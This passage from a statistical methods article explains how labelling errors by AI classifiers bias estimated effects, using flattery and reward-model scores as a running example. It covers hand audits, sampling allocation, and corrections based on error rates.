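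The model flagged only 6.9% of postings as remote, about half the true share, which also raised the regression's weight on the effect for the treated from 81% to 92%. Farahat attributes about four fifths of the total bias to smaller estimated effects and one fifth to the change in weights.

Checking the flagged postings would have revealed almost none of this. 12% of the flags disagreed with the employers' markings, but 86% of those apparent false positives described remote jobs in their text. About 95% of the flags were correct when judged against the text.

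Farahat also corrected the estimate using 650 hand-checked postings, without using the employers' markings as the standard for most of them. The corrected gap was about 0.14, which makes the original estimate of 0.086 nearly 40% too low. The 95% interval, roughly 0.08 to 0.19, includes the original estimate, but the correction is more convincing than the interval alone suggests because the corrected gap is close to the employers' figure of 0.150.

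The miss rate for flattery could be much lower than 55% if a written rule defines flattery by the content of a response. The labeller would then miss flattery only by overlooking something in the text. In the study, about half of the postings that the model missed did not mention where the employee would work, so no reader could have labelled them correctly from the text.

### More data, same bias

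Labelling more texts makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias from wrong labels. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when labelling error is about as large as sampling error, the usual confidence intervals have roughly the right width but the wrong center.

Suppose rewards in the running example have a standard deviation of 1 within both the flagged and unflagged groups, and the error is nondifferential. The bias is then −0.295 at every sample size, but the confidence interval narrows as the sample grows. A 95% interval contains the true effect about 64% of the time with 200 responses, about 5% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000, when a typical interval runs from 0.65 to 0.76.

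Farahat found the same pattern by repeatedly drawing samples from the job postings. Intervals based on the employers' markings contained the benchmark about 95% of the time at every sample size. Intervals based on the model's labels contained it less than 10% of the time with 10,000 postings, and in none of the 200 samples of 35,618 postings. Treating every posting whose location was just "United States" as remote raised recall from 45% to 72%. Coverage then fell more slowly as the samples grew, but at the full sample size the intervals still contained the benchmark only 16% of the time.

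### Reasons to expect differential error in alignment work

Researchers have measured differential error in the toxicity classifier that TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined and in the job postings, both outside alignment. To measure it for a reward model, they would have to compare the rewards of texts the labeller caught with those of texts it missed, and finding the missed texts requires hand-checking ones it did not flag. The evidence from alignment work is less direct. It shows that labelling errors cluster in certain kinds of text, and that some features of those texts are related to reward.

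The labeller and the reward model read the same text, so whatever makes an attribute hard to recognise may also affect the score. Subtle or mixed cases are likely examples. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two language-model judges disagreed on 530 tutoring responses, and the researchers classified 520 of them as sycophantic. The difficult cases tended to combine reassurance, hedging, partial concession and correction. In a random sample of 100 cases where the judges agreed, the researchers also found 10 sycophantic responses that both judges had missed.

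Refusals show a similar pattern. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" against human labels for 200 responses. The list had 93% precision but missed 41 of 94 refusals, most of them worded indirectly. Despite the high precision, an effect estimated with these labels would be only 0.64 times the true effect, even if the errors were nondifferential. The paper instead used a fine-tuned language model, which agreed with the human labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other.

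Better classifiers still have trouble with partial refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the responses that human annotators disagreed about were partly compliant, and the classifier labeled them refusals. *RAW* (2026), which uses a language model's refusal label as its treatment, lists responses of the form "I cannot do X, but here is Y" as likely false positives. Users and reward models could easily react differently to these than to flat refusals or full compliance, so the labeling error could be related to the outcome. *RAW* tests how much of this error would overturn its results but does not measure how much there is.

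Errors can also cluster because the labeller has no suitable category. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a judge that scored a food-ordering agent on intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and scored 113 of those cases under brand voice. Only one of its notes was about tone. An analyst who used "brand voice problem" as a treatment would mostly estimate the effect of ordering problems.

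Length could produce differential error if it affects both detection and reward. Its link with reward is well documented. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found an average correlation of 0.316 in absolute value across five reward models, and *PIKA* (2025) reports 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. *One Bias After Another* found a rank correlation of 0.369, which rose to 0.441 after a correction. The link varies, though, and when Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length, the correlation within prompts became negative for four of the five models on one dataset.

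Models can miss an attribute more often in long texts or in short ones. The remote jobs that Qwen missed were in long postings. But in *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), models reading phone call transcripts mostly missed frustration in short turns, with 18 to 23 misses and at most 5 false alarms across 55 turns. A short text may contain too little evidence, while the evidence in a long one may be hard to find. If a reward model favors length, missing long flattering responses makes the estimated effect too small, and missing short ones makes it too large.

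Sycophancy labels have no consistent relationship with response length. Judges in *The Granularity Gap* tended to give longer responses higher sycophancy scores. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that a language model labelled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A separate measure, based on simple verdicts from the models, showed no reliable link with length. None of these correlations can distinguish labelling errors from real differences in length between sycophantic and other responses.

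Shared training data is the most speculative reason. If the labeller and the reward model learned from similar data, both might respond to the same irrelevant cues, such as a warm tone. The labeller would then flag warm responses that contain no flattery, the reward model would score them highly, and the effect of flattery would look too large. *Preference Leakage* (2025) offers some indirect support. It measured how strongly judges comparing answers favored models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average bias was 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, 8.9% when a model from the same family had, and 2.8% when the two models were unrelated. The study did not test whether a labeller and a reward model make the same mistakes about an attribute.

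## Checking the labels by hand

Researchers need an audit to find out how many flattering responses a classifier missed and whether those responses receive unusual rewards, because neither can be learned from the labels alone. In an audit, people read a sample of the texts and record whether each one is flattering.

Many researchers read only texts that the labeller flagged and count how many flags are correct. In the running example, this would give a precision of 78%. But the precision would be the same whether the classifier had missed none of the flattery or 80% of it, because every miss is among the unflagged responses. Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 job postings at random and read only the 26 that their classifier had flagged as remote, nine of which were not. Farahat points out that this check cannot measure misses. Later work on the same postings assumed that misses equalled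 false positives. That assumption would have been badly wrong for the LinkedIn postings, where Qwen's misses outnumbered its false positives by almost nine to one.

### How to run an audit

Farahat's audit procedure needs only small changes for experiments on flattery:

1. Write a rule for what counts as flattery, including awkward cases such as stock openings and deserved praise.
2. Divide the texts into flagged and unflagged groups, and subdivide these by prompt type if that is useful. Draw texts at random from every group, and record each text's probability of being drawn.
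3. Shuffle the drawn texts, and remove the outcome, the label and the name of the group.
4. Have two readers code each text independently and copy out the phrase that decided the verdict. They mark a text "undetermined" if it does not settle the question.
5. Record how often the readers agreed. Then settle their disagreements with a written rule that treats similar cases alike.
6. Give each text a weight equal to one divided by its probability of being drawn.

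Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied the same kind of written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without discussing difficult cases. They measured how well they agreed with each other using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, and flattery is probably more like emotive rhetoric. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A low alpha does not always mean the instructions are bad. In four of the studies the attribute was rare, and alpha was below 0.45 even though pairs of readers agreed on more than 85% of the texts.

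Nakamura and colleagues also found that language models disagree most about the texts that people disagree about. They suggest having several models label a pilot sample and reading the texts on which the models disagree, which is an easy way to find gaps in the rule. But these texts are unusually hard, so adding them to the audit as if they were a random sample would exaggerate the error rates. An analyst can still count them by making "models disagree" one of the groups in step 2.

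### What 1,000 readings show

In the running example, an analyst with time for 1,000 readings might draw 300 flagged and 700 unflagged responses. On average, the readers would find this:

| | Responses read | Flattering | Plain | Responses each reading stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 of 1,800 | 233 | 67 | 6.0 |
| Unflagged | 700 of 8,200 | 51 | 649 | 11.7 |

Multiplying by the weights in the last column gives 1,400 correct flags and 600 misses, which are the true counts. An analyst who forgot the weights would calculate a miss rate of 51 / 284 = 18% instead of 30%, and a false-positive rate of 9% instead of 5%.

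The weights also magnify sampling error. The number of misses in a sample of 700 has a standard deviation of about 6.6. Each miss stands for 11.7 responses, so the estimated total of 600 misses has a standard error of about 77. The number of correct flags in the other sample also has a standard deviation of about 6.6, but each stands for only 6 responses, so the standard error of their total is about 39. The estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 35%.

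Having the classifier label more responses would not narrow this interval. If it labelled 100,000 responses and people still read 1,000, each unflagged response they read would stand for 117 unflagged responses.

Undetermined texts carry the same weights. If the readers could not classify 14 of the 700 unflagged responses, those 14 would represent 164 responses. Counting them all as plain leaves the miss rate at 30%, and counting them all as flattering raises it to 35%. Farahat reports results under two such assignments, and Nakamura and colleagues propose similar bounds for ambiguous texts.

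### Dividing a fixed budget

A standard rule from survey sampling, due to Jerzy Neyman, allocates readings to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation within the group of whatever the analyst wants to estimate. For the total number of flattering responses in the running example, the rule gives 260 readings of flagged responses and 740 of unflagged ones.

To correct an estimated effect, Farahat applies the rule to (A − L) × (Y − μ1), where μ1 is the average outcome of texts with the attribute. This is zero for every correctly labelled text, so the rule assigns more readings to groups with many errors or whose mislabelled texts have outcomes far from μ1. With nondifferential error and a standard deviation of 1 in the rewards of both flattering and plain responses, it gives about 340 flagged and 660 unflagged readings. Reading 300 flagged and 700 unflagged texts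 is a reasonable compromise between the two goals.

Splitting the unflagged group further, into feedback and factual answers, can make the estimated number of misses more precise. In the variant where flattery is more common in feedback, 19% of the unflagged feedback responses flatter the user, compared with 3% of the unflagged factual answers. A random draw of 700 would contain about 200 feedback responses and 500 factual answers. Drawing 350 of each instead, according to Neyman's rule, lowers the standard error from 77 to 66 with the same total of 700 responses to read.

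These calculations use error rates that nobody knows in advance, so the audit starts with a pilot. Farahat recommends 150 to 300 texts, with at least two from every group. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, Neyman's rule, applied literally, would assign that group no further readings, even though its error rate might be low rather than zero. Farahat instead uses the rule of three, which puts the true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence when none of n texts has an error.

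The largest unflagged group contained 28,500 job postings, and each reading in the first round stood for about 300 of them. The readers found no remote jobs in that round, but up to 3.3% of the group could still have been remote, enough to move the estimated effect on the untreated by 0.03 to 0.08. A second round brought the total to 336 readings, still with no remote jobs, and lowered that upper limit to 0.9%.

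A pilot can also show which kind of error further readings should target. Farahat's first 350 readings found 62 misses and 8 false positives. After weighting, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval, 58% to 99%), so it made sense to draw further readings from the unflagged texts. A simulated pilot of 400 texts found only four misses, too few to show which kind of error contributed more to the bias. A text that could have been drawn in either round needs a combined selection probability. If its chance was 10% in the first round and 5% in the second, the combined probability is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

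Farahat simulated many audits to find out how large one must be. The standard error of the corrected effect on the treated was roughly a constant divided by the square root of the number of readings. With Qwen's labels, the constant was 1.4 to 1.6, so a standard error of 0.05 would require 750 to 1,100 readings. With higher-recall labels, about 550 would be enough. The constant depends on the outcome as well as the labels, so a study of reward scores would have to estimate its own constant from the pilot.

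Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider the simpler goal of estimating the share of responses that are correct. After a pilot of about ten texts of each kind, their rule divides the hand-labelled texts by true status instead of by flag. For the share of flattering responses in the running example, their variance formula gives a split of nearly two plain responses to each flattering one. The classifier errs more often on flattering responses, but this is outweighed by there being four times as many plain ones. An auditor learns a text's true status only by reading it, so the only way to approach this split is to choose how many flagged and unflagged texts to draw.

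### Hiding the outcome from readers

Readers who can see the outcome may let it influence their verdicts, which would create differential error in the audit itself. Farahat found some evidence of this when a person read 200 job postings with the salary visible and later reread them with it hidden. A posting with twice the pay was about 10 percentage points more likely to be judged "remote" when the salary was visible, and 3 or 4 points more likely when it was hidden. The evidence is suggestive, since the estimated difference between the two slopes of verdict on pay is 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.18. Using the blind verdicts lowered the corrected effect on the treated by about 0.013.

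A reward score is easy to hide because it is not part of the response. When the outcome is what the user did next, the transcript may show it, and someone has to mask that part.

Masking too much can also cause errors. Farahat first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but some of those sentences also said the job was remote. In 6 to 12% of postings, this removed evidence that readers needed. Masking only the amounts solved the problem, and rereading the affected postings changed four verdicts about remote status. Similarly, an auditor studying flattery and user decisions should mask the user's final choice but keep the rest of the exchange.

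Language models may need blinding too. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) found that a model's scores can shift when its prompt reveals how they will be used. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the sentiment of company earnings calls, with or without a sentence in the prompt saying that the rating would help predict stock returns. The added sentence made the ratings better predictors of returns before the model's knowledge cutoff but not afterwards, which suggests the model was using what it had learned about those returns. Hints earlier in the conversation had much the same effect, and telling the model not to rely on later outcomes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In Farahat's audit, however, the model reader's verdicts were about equally related to pay whether or not it had the salary.

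A model that labels text for flattery is unlikely to have seen the reward scores in training. Its labels could still be influenced by a prompt that mentions the hypothesis that flattery raises reward, so the safest prompt gives the coding rule and the text without mentioning the study's purpose.

### When the readers are wrong too

Readers who label blind still make mistakes. Farahat's two readers agreed on only 67 to 73% of postings before they settled their differences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53 to 0.55. Most disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote. A written rule could settle those disagreements, but not cases where both readers made the same mistake.

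A correction based on an audit removes the difference between the labeller's verdicts and the readers' verdicts, but not the readers' own errors. With enough readings, it gives the estimate the analyst would have obtained if people had labelled every text. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, show that when human ratings are noisy, this estimate is attenuated. It equals the true coefficient multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings, and reading more texts doesn't remove the attenuation.

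The gap can be large even with good readers. In the running example, a reader who misses 10% of the flattering responses and wrongly flags 5% of the plain ones is right 94% of the time, and two such readers with independent errors would agree on 89% of responses. If this reader labelled all 10,000 responses, 18% of the flagged ones would be plain and 2.6% of the unflagged ones would flatter. The formula for nondifferential error then gives an estimated effect of 1 − 0.18 − 0.026 = 0.79. A correction that relied on this reader would therefore move the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.79, although the true effect is 1.0.

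The correction could sometimes make estimates less accurate. Overgoor and colleagues collected 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 television advertisements. For some features, the uncorrected estimates from language-model labels were closer than the human-label estimates to a benchmark adjusted for reliability. This happened mostly for features on which people disagreed most, and the usual validation measures did not easily identify them. The benchmark is only a proxy for the truth, so these cases do not prove that the models were better.

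### What a second reader can recover

Overgoor and colleagues propose using a second, independent rater as an instrument for the first. The textbook estimate is a ratio, like the one for perceived flattery. Its numerator is the difference in average reward between the responses the second rater flags and the rest, and its denominator is the difference in how often the first rater flags those two groups. The ratio equals the true effect if the raters' errors are independent of each other, of the true value and of the outcome.

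With yes/no labels, however, errors cannot be independent of the true value, because a flattering response can only be mislabelled as plain, and vice versa. With two of the readers described above, the difference in reward is 0.79 and the difference in the first reader's flags is 0.67, so the estimate is 1.18, which is too high. It still serves as an upper bound, because the true effect lies between 0.79 and 1.18 as long as the errors are nondifferential and independent between readers.

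The analyst can learn more from two readers if each reader's error rates are the same in two groups, one where the attribute is more common than in the other. The two types of prompt in the variant could serve as these groups. For each type, the analyst can observe how often both readers flag a response, how often only the first does and how often only the second does. From these six numbers, the analyst can solve for six unknowns without knowing the truth about any response. The unknowns are the share of flattering responses in each type and each reader's miss rate and false-positive rate.

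Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, uses this idea to correct for errors in human annotation. The method needs several assumptions:

- The readers annotate a random sample of texts and cannot see the other variables in the analysis.
- Once the true label is known, one reader's error says nothing about the other's.
- Nothing else in the text affects a reader's chance of error once the true label is known.
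- For every true label, each reader is right more than half the time, which rules out a mirror-image solution in which both are usually wrong. The readers must also agree on most texts.

The conditions on errors are hard to meet. Nakamura explains that vague coding rules violate them, because readers then fill the gaps with their own reasoning. For example, a researcher may count a speech as favorable to immigration if it either values immigrants or supports looser restrictions, while the readers require both. The readers will then mislabel the same speeches. The later study by Nakamura and colleagues suggests that such shared errors are common, since people and language models found the same texts difficult. If two readers both overlook tactful flattery, the method treats their agreement as evidence that the response is plain.

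Nakamura suggests testing the assumptions on about 100 texts that the researcher has labelled very carefully. A permutation test can check whether the readers' errors are independent on those texts, though it has little power when texts are complex and the sample is small. Nakamura developed the full method for studies in which the text is the outcome. The readers' error rates could be useful when the text is the treatment, but the rest of the estimator would have to be rederived. For most alignment experiments, a clearer labelling rule and careful reconciliation of the readers' disagreements are likely to help more than this method.

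### Language models as readers

A stronger language model can replace one of the two readers if it applies the rule about as consistently as people do. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on their 14 tasks. In the half of the tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human readers. They recommend rejecting any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. Researchers should run this test on texts from their own study, because agreement varied widely between tasks.

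Farahat paired a language model with a person who could not read every posting. The person read all the postings that the model called remote or ambiguous, all those where its verdict conflicted with the employer's marking, and a random sample of the rest. In a random check of postings that the model had called on-site or uninformative, the person overturned none of the 38 verdicts that mattered for remote status. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three, up to 8% of such verdicts could still be wrong. In the running example, an 8% error rate among the 7,600 plain unflagged responses would mean about 600 errors, as many as all the misses the audit is meant to count.

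A human reader is still needed when a strong model agrees with the labeller, because agreement "cannot distinguish joint correctness from shared error" (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). For example, if a stronger model reads the 700 unflagged responses and repeats 80% of the classifier's 51 misses, it agrees with the classifier on 99% of the responses and finds only 10 misses. The estimated miss rate is then 8%, although the true rate is 30%.

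Several studies have found that models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that grades texts against written criteria. Language models judging the same items repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated the errors too. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters could have followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

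Checking the labels with a model from another company may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between two frontier models' errors was about 0.4 whether or not the models came from the same company. The correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one was 0.07. A smaller model is therefore a more independent check on a frontier labeller, but it makes many more errors. A person still has to read some of the texts on which the models agree, especially the unflagged ones.

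### Texts the audit does not cover

An audit estimates the labeller's error rates only for the texts the sample came from. If the analyst audits original responses and then uses the same labeller to check rewrites, the error rates on the rewrites may be quite different. For example, a rewriter might add obvious praise that the labeller nearly always detects, or tactful praise that it usually misses.

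The second possibility is easy to mistake for a failure of the rewriter. If a rewriter successfully adds tactful flattery to all 1,000 plain responses but the labeller misses 60% of it, the labeller will flag 400 rewrites. An analyst who corrects that count using the original miss rate of 30% and false-positive rate of 5% will conclude that only about 54% of the rewrites worked.

Lee and colleagues show that some corrections become biased when the hand-labelled texts and the texts under study come from different distributions. Their own correction allows the share of texts with the attribute to differ between the two sets. But it uses the error rates measured in the hand-labelled texts, so those rates must also hold in the texts under study, and a new writing style can change them.

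Texts from a new model raise the same problem, since that model may flatter in different ways. The remote-work classifier that Battaglia and colleagues used shows how much performance can vary. In their sample, 9 of its 26 flags (35%) were wrong. When Farahat ran it on the LinkedIn postings, 54% of its flags disagreed with the employers' markings. The first figure comes from few flags, and part of the gap reflects different definitions of remote work.

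If the texts have been rewritten or come from a new model, the analyst needs to draw new samples of flagged and unflagged texts from them. Readers should receive these mixed with originals, with no indication of their source. If only the labeller changes and the texts stay the same, the old readings remain valid. The new labeller can label the audited texts, and the analyst can compare its labels with the existing human verdicts using the original weights.

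## Correcting with error rates alone

Sometimes an analyst knows how often a classifier errs but cannot match the checked texts to their outcomes. A developer may publish a refusal classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate without the texts, or a company may not let the people who check its labels see what users did next. Farahat considers error-rate corrections the right tool in such cases. For example, researchers may validate a classifier that infers ethnicity from names by using a voter roll, which records ethnicity but not the outcome they are studying.

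### How common is the attribute?

The simplest correction estimates the share of responses that flatter the user. In the running example, the classifier flags 18% of all responses, made up of 70% of the flattering ones and 5% of the others. If s is the true share, then

0.18 = 0.70 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The 0.70 is the test's sensitivity (one minus the miss rate), and the 0.95 is its specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags both kinds of text equally often.

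The error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that takes this into account:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/n0 + s² × m(1 − m)/n1] / J²

Here p is the flagged share among n labelled texts, f is the false-positive rate measured on n0 plain texts, and m is the miss rate measured on n1 flattering ones. With 10,000 labelled responses and 200 checked texts of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 16% to 24%. If the analyst knew the error rates exactly, the interval would run from 19% to 21%. Labelling more responses shrinks only the first term, which is already the smallest.

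If the checked texts are a random sample of the texts under study, the correction may not be worth making. In the running example, counting the flattering responses among 1,000 checked ones gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the same 1,000 only to estimate the model's error rates, and then correcting the model's labels, gives 1.4 points even with unlimited model labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction is more precise than a direct count. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity meets it only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met the condition.

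### From shares to effects

Wood-Doughty and colleagues extend the same algebra to effects, using a method that Judea Pearl had worked out for mismeasured variables in general. With N1 texts that have the attribute and N0 that lack it, the classifier produces these counts:

flagged = (1 − m) × N1 + f × N0

unflagged = m × N1 + (1 − f) × N0

The four coefficients form a two-by-two matrix, and inverting it recovers the true counts:

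N1 = [(1 − f) × flagged − f × unflagged] / (1 − m − f)

N0 = [(1 − m) × unflagged − m × flagged] / (1 − m − f)

Wood-Doughty and colleagues have a yes/no outcome and a yes/no confounder, so they split the texts into four groups, one for each combination, and apply the inversion to each group separately. They use the corrected counts to calculate how common the outcome is with and without the treatment at each level of the confounder, then average over the levels.

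A reward score is continuous, but an analyst can apply the same inversion to total rewards. In the running example, the flagged responses have a total reward of 3,200 and the unflagged ones 8,800:

number of flattering responses = (0.95 × 1,800 − 0.05 × 8,200) / 0.65 = 2,000

their total reward = (0.95 × 3,200 − 0.05 × 8,800) / 0.65 = 4,000

The flattering responses therefore average 2.0. The same calculation gives 8,000 plain responses with a total reward of 8,000, an average of 1.0. The corrected effect is the difference, 1.0, up from 0.705.

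The formula needs error rates that divide by the column totals of the two-by-two table. Wood-Doughty and colleagues print it with error rates that divide by the row totals, and an analyst who used those would get an effect of 1.15. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (Lee and Wood-Doughty, 2024) correctly writes the matrix with the probability of each label given the truth.

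If there are confounders, the analyst inverts the matrix within each group. In the variant with two types of prompt, this turns the estimates of 1.66 for feedback and 0.15 for factual answers into the true effects of 2.3 and 0.3. It also recovers the number of flattering responses to each type of prompt, so the analyst can calculate the ATT of 1.8, the ATU of 0.8 and the ATE of 1.0.

### When the correction falls short

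Inverting the total rewards is valid only if the error is nondifferential, because the method treats missed flattery as having the same average reward as caught flattery. It also requires the right error rates. The table shows the results in the running example when either condition fails.

| Situation | True effect | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondifferential error, correct rates | 1.0 | 0.705 | 1.00 |
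| Missed flattery scores 0.5 higher than caught flattery | 1.0 | 0.562 | 0.80 |
| The same, but flattery has no effect | 0 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| False positives score 1.0 higher than other plain responses | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| Nondifferential error, false-positive rate taken as 2% instead of 5% | 1.0 | 0.705 | 0.85 |

When the error rates are correct, the method amounts to dividing the labelled gap by 0.705, the factor by which nondifferential error shrinks it. When missed flattery scores higher, the labelled gap also contains a bias of −0.142, and the division enlarges that bias to −0.20. The correction then brings the estimate closer to the truth if the effect is 1.0, but moves it further away if the effect is zero. In the fourth row, two biases almost cancel before the correction, which removes one and enlarges the other.

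The result in the last row can arise without differential error. An analyst might take the 2% from a validation on other texts, where plain responses were easier to recognise. The corrected count of flattering responses would then be about 2,350 instead of 2,000. The extra 350 would in effect be plain responses, which would lower the group's average reward from 2.0 to 1.85.

A mistaken miss rate would distort the estimate less here. The corrected average for flattering responses depends only on the false-positive rate, and the corrected average for plain responses depends only on the miss rate. Taking the miss rate as 10% instead of 30% would leave some flattery among the plain responses, but plain responses are so numerous that the estimate would fall only to 0.94. When an attribute is rare and the error is nondifferential, the false-positive rate is therefore the one the analyst needs to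 know precisely.

### Small denominators

When the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to one, the classifier flags both kinds of text equally often. The labels then contain no information about the attribute, and the formula divides by zero. Estimates become unstable well before the sum reaches one. In the next table, 20% of responses are again flattering, the true effect is 1.0 and the error is nondifferential. The analyst knows the miss rate but gets the false-positive rate wrong by one percentage point.

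| Miss rate | False-positive rate | Uncorrected | Corrected, rate one point too low | Corrected, rate one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 55% | 35% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| 60% | 35% | 0.03 | 0.60 | Division by zero |

The correction can be just as unstable with a good classifier if the attribute is rare. Suppose only 1% of responses flatter, and the classifier again misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 5.65% of all responses, barely more than the 5% it would flag if none flattered. If the analyst's estimate of the false-positive rate is one percentage point too low, the correction gives an effect of 0.40. If it is one point too high, the estimated number of flattering responses is negative, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

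Wood-Doughty and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the method on simulated data and on Yelp reviews. For Yelp, the treatment was a positive rating, which a classifier predicted from the review's words, and the outcome was whether readers had marked the review as useful. The corrected estimates fluctuated enormously, partly because small changes in the estimated error rates produced large changes in the effect. On the simulated data, making no correction worked better because the nearly perfect classifier left little bias to remove, and the correction mostly added noise.

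A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose rewards in the running example have a standard deviation of 1 among both flattering and plain responses. If the analyst knew the error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected effect would run from about 0.92 to 1.08. With rates estimated from 200 texts of each kind, it runs from about 0.80 to 1.20. More than four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so checking more plain texts would narrow the interval much more than checking more flattering ones.

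Lee and Wood-Doughty separated the two sources of uncertainty in a study of whether an ultrasound scan of the heart reduced deaths among 4,735 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used a language model to infer whether each patient smoked, a possible confounder, and took its error rates from 101 hand-labelled records in another dataset. Their corrected odds ratio was 0.89, where a value below 1 means lower odds of death for patients who had the scan. The 95% interval was 0.87 to 0.90 when they resampled only the patients, 0.77 to 0.98 when they resampled only the 101 records, and 0.60 to 0.98 when they resampled both.

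Resampling can still miss some uncertainty. None of the 90 records of people who were not current smokers had been mislabelled as "current smoker," so the estimated false-positive rate was zero in every resample. For current smokers, the interval for the ratio of death risks ran from 0.92 to 0.92. By the rule of three, however, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as about 3%.

### Likelihood and simulation-extrapolation

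A likelihood model uses each text's outcome as well as the same error rates. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with an average of 2.0 for flattering responses and 1.0 for plain ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A flagged response has a 78% chance of being flattering before the analyst looks at its reward. A reward of 2.4 raises that chance to 90%, and a reward of 0.6 lowers it to 59%. The analyst doesn't know the two averages in advance, so an algorithm estimates them, along with the share of flattering responses, by finding the values that make the observed labels and rewards most probable.

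TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the three parts of such a model. The main model relates the outcome to the true attribute, the error model gives the chance of each label, and the exposure model gives the chance that a text has the attribute. For a text nobody has checked, the likelihood adds up the cases where it has the attribute and where it doesn't, weighted by their probabilities. An analyst who has only published error rates can fix the error model at those values. The results then depend on the assumed shape of the rewards, and the intervals are too narrow unless the analyst allows for uncertainty in the published rates.

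In simulation-extrapolation, the analyst adds more errors to the labels, measures how much the estimate shrinks, and extends the trend back to zero error. In the running example, the analyst would remove the flag from a random 30% of flagged responses and add one to a random 5% of unflagged responses. This lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.49, and a second round lowers it to 0.33. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.99 at zero error, close to the true effect. A straight line through the first two points would give only 0.92, so the result depends on the choice of curve.

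If missed flattery scores 0.5 higher than caught flattery, the same quadratic gives only 0.79. The added errors are random, so the analyst learns nothing from them about errors related to the reward.

Lee and Wood-Doughty also tried a version of simulation-extrapolation for categories, which gave an odds ratio of 0.90, close to the matrix method's 0.89. But when they resampled the 101 records, the interval was only 0.90 to 0.91. They could not fully explain why it was so narrow, and the interval is hard to trust because the error rates are based on so few records.

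### Correcting a regression coefficient

Battaglia and colleagues derive a correction that an analyst can apply directly to a regression, and Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, restate it in a more general form:

corrected coefficients = (I + Γ₊F₊ + Γ₋F₋) × estimated coefficients

F₊ is the share of all texts that are false positives, and F₋ is the share that are misses. The papers call these false-positive and false-negative rates, but in the running example they are 4% and 6%, not the 5% and 30% used so far. I is the identity matrix. The analyst calculates the matrices Γ₊ and Γ₋ from the labels and the controls, so the formula needs no information about the errors beyond F₊ and F₋.

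With no controls, the correction multiplies the labelled gap by 1 + FDR + FOR, whereas an exact correction would divide it by 1 − FDR − FOR. The two corrections give almost the same result when errors are rare. With an FDR of 4% and an FOR of 1%, the correction without controls recovers 99.8% of the true effect. In the running example, where FDR and FOR add up to almost 30%, it raises the estimate from 0.705 to only 0.91.

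Battaglia and colleagues designed the correction for accurate classifiers and very large datasets, where even rare errors can matter more than sampling error. It can work with far fewer hand-checked texts than labelled ones. In their simulation, the corrected intervals performed well in that situation, while intervals from an instrumental-variable method contained the true value too rarely. When they applied the correction to remote work and pay in separate occupations, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals.

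The correction relies on several assumptions beyond rare errors:

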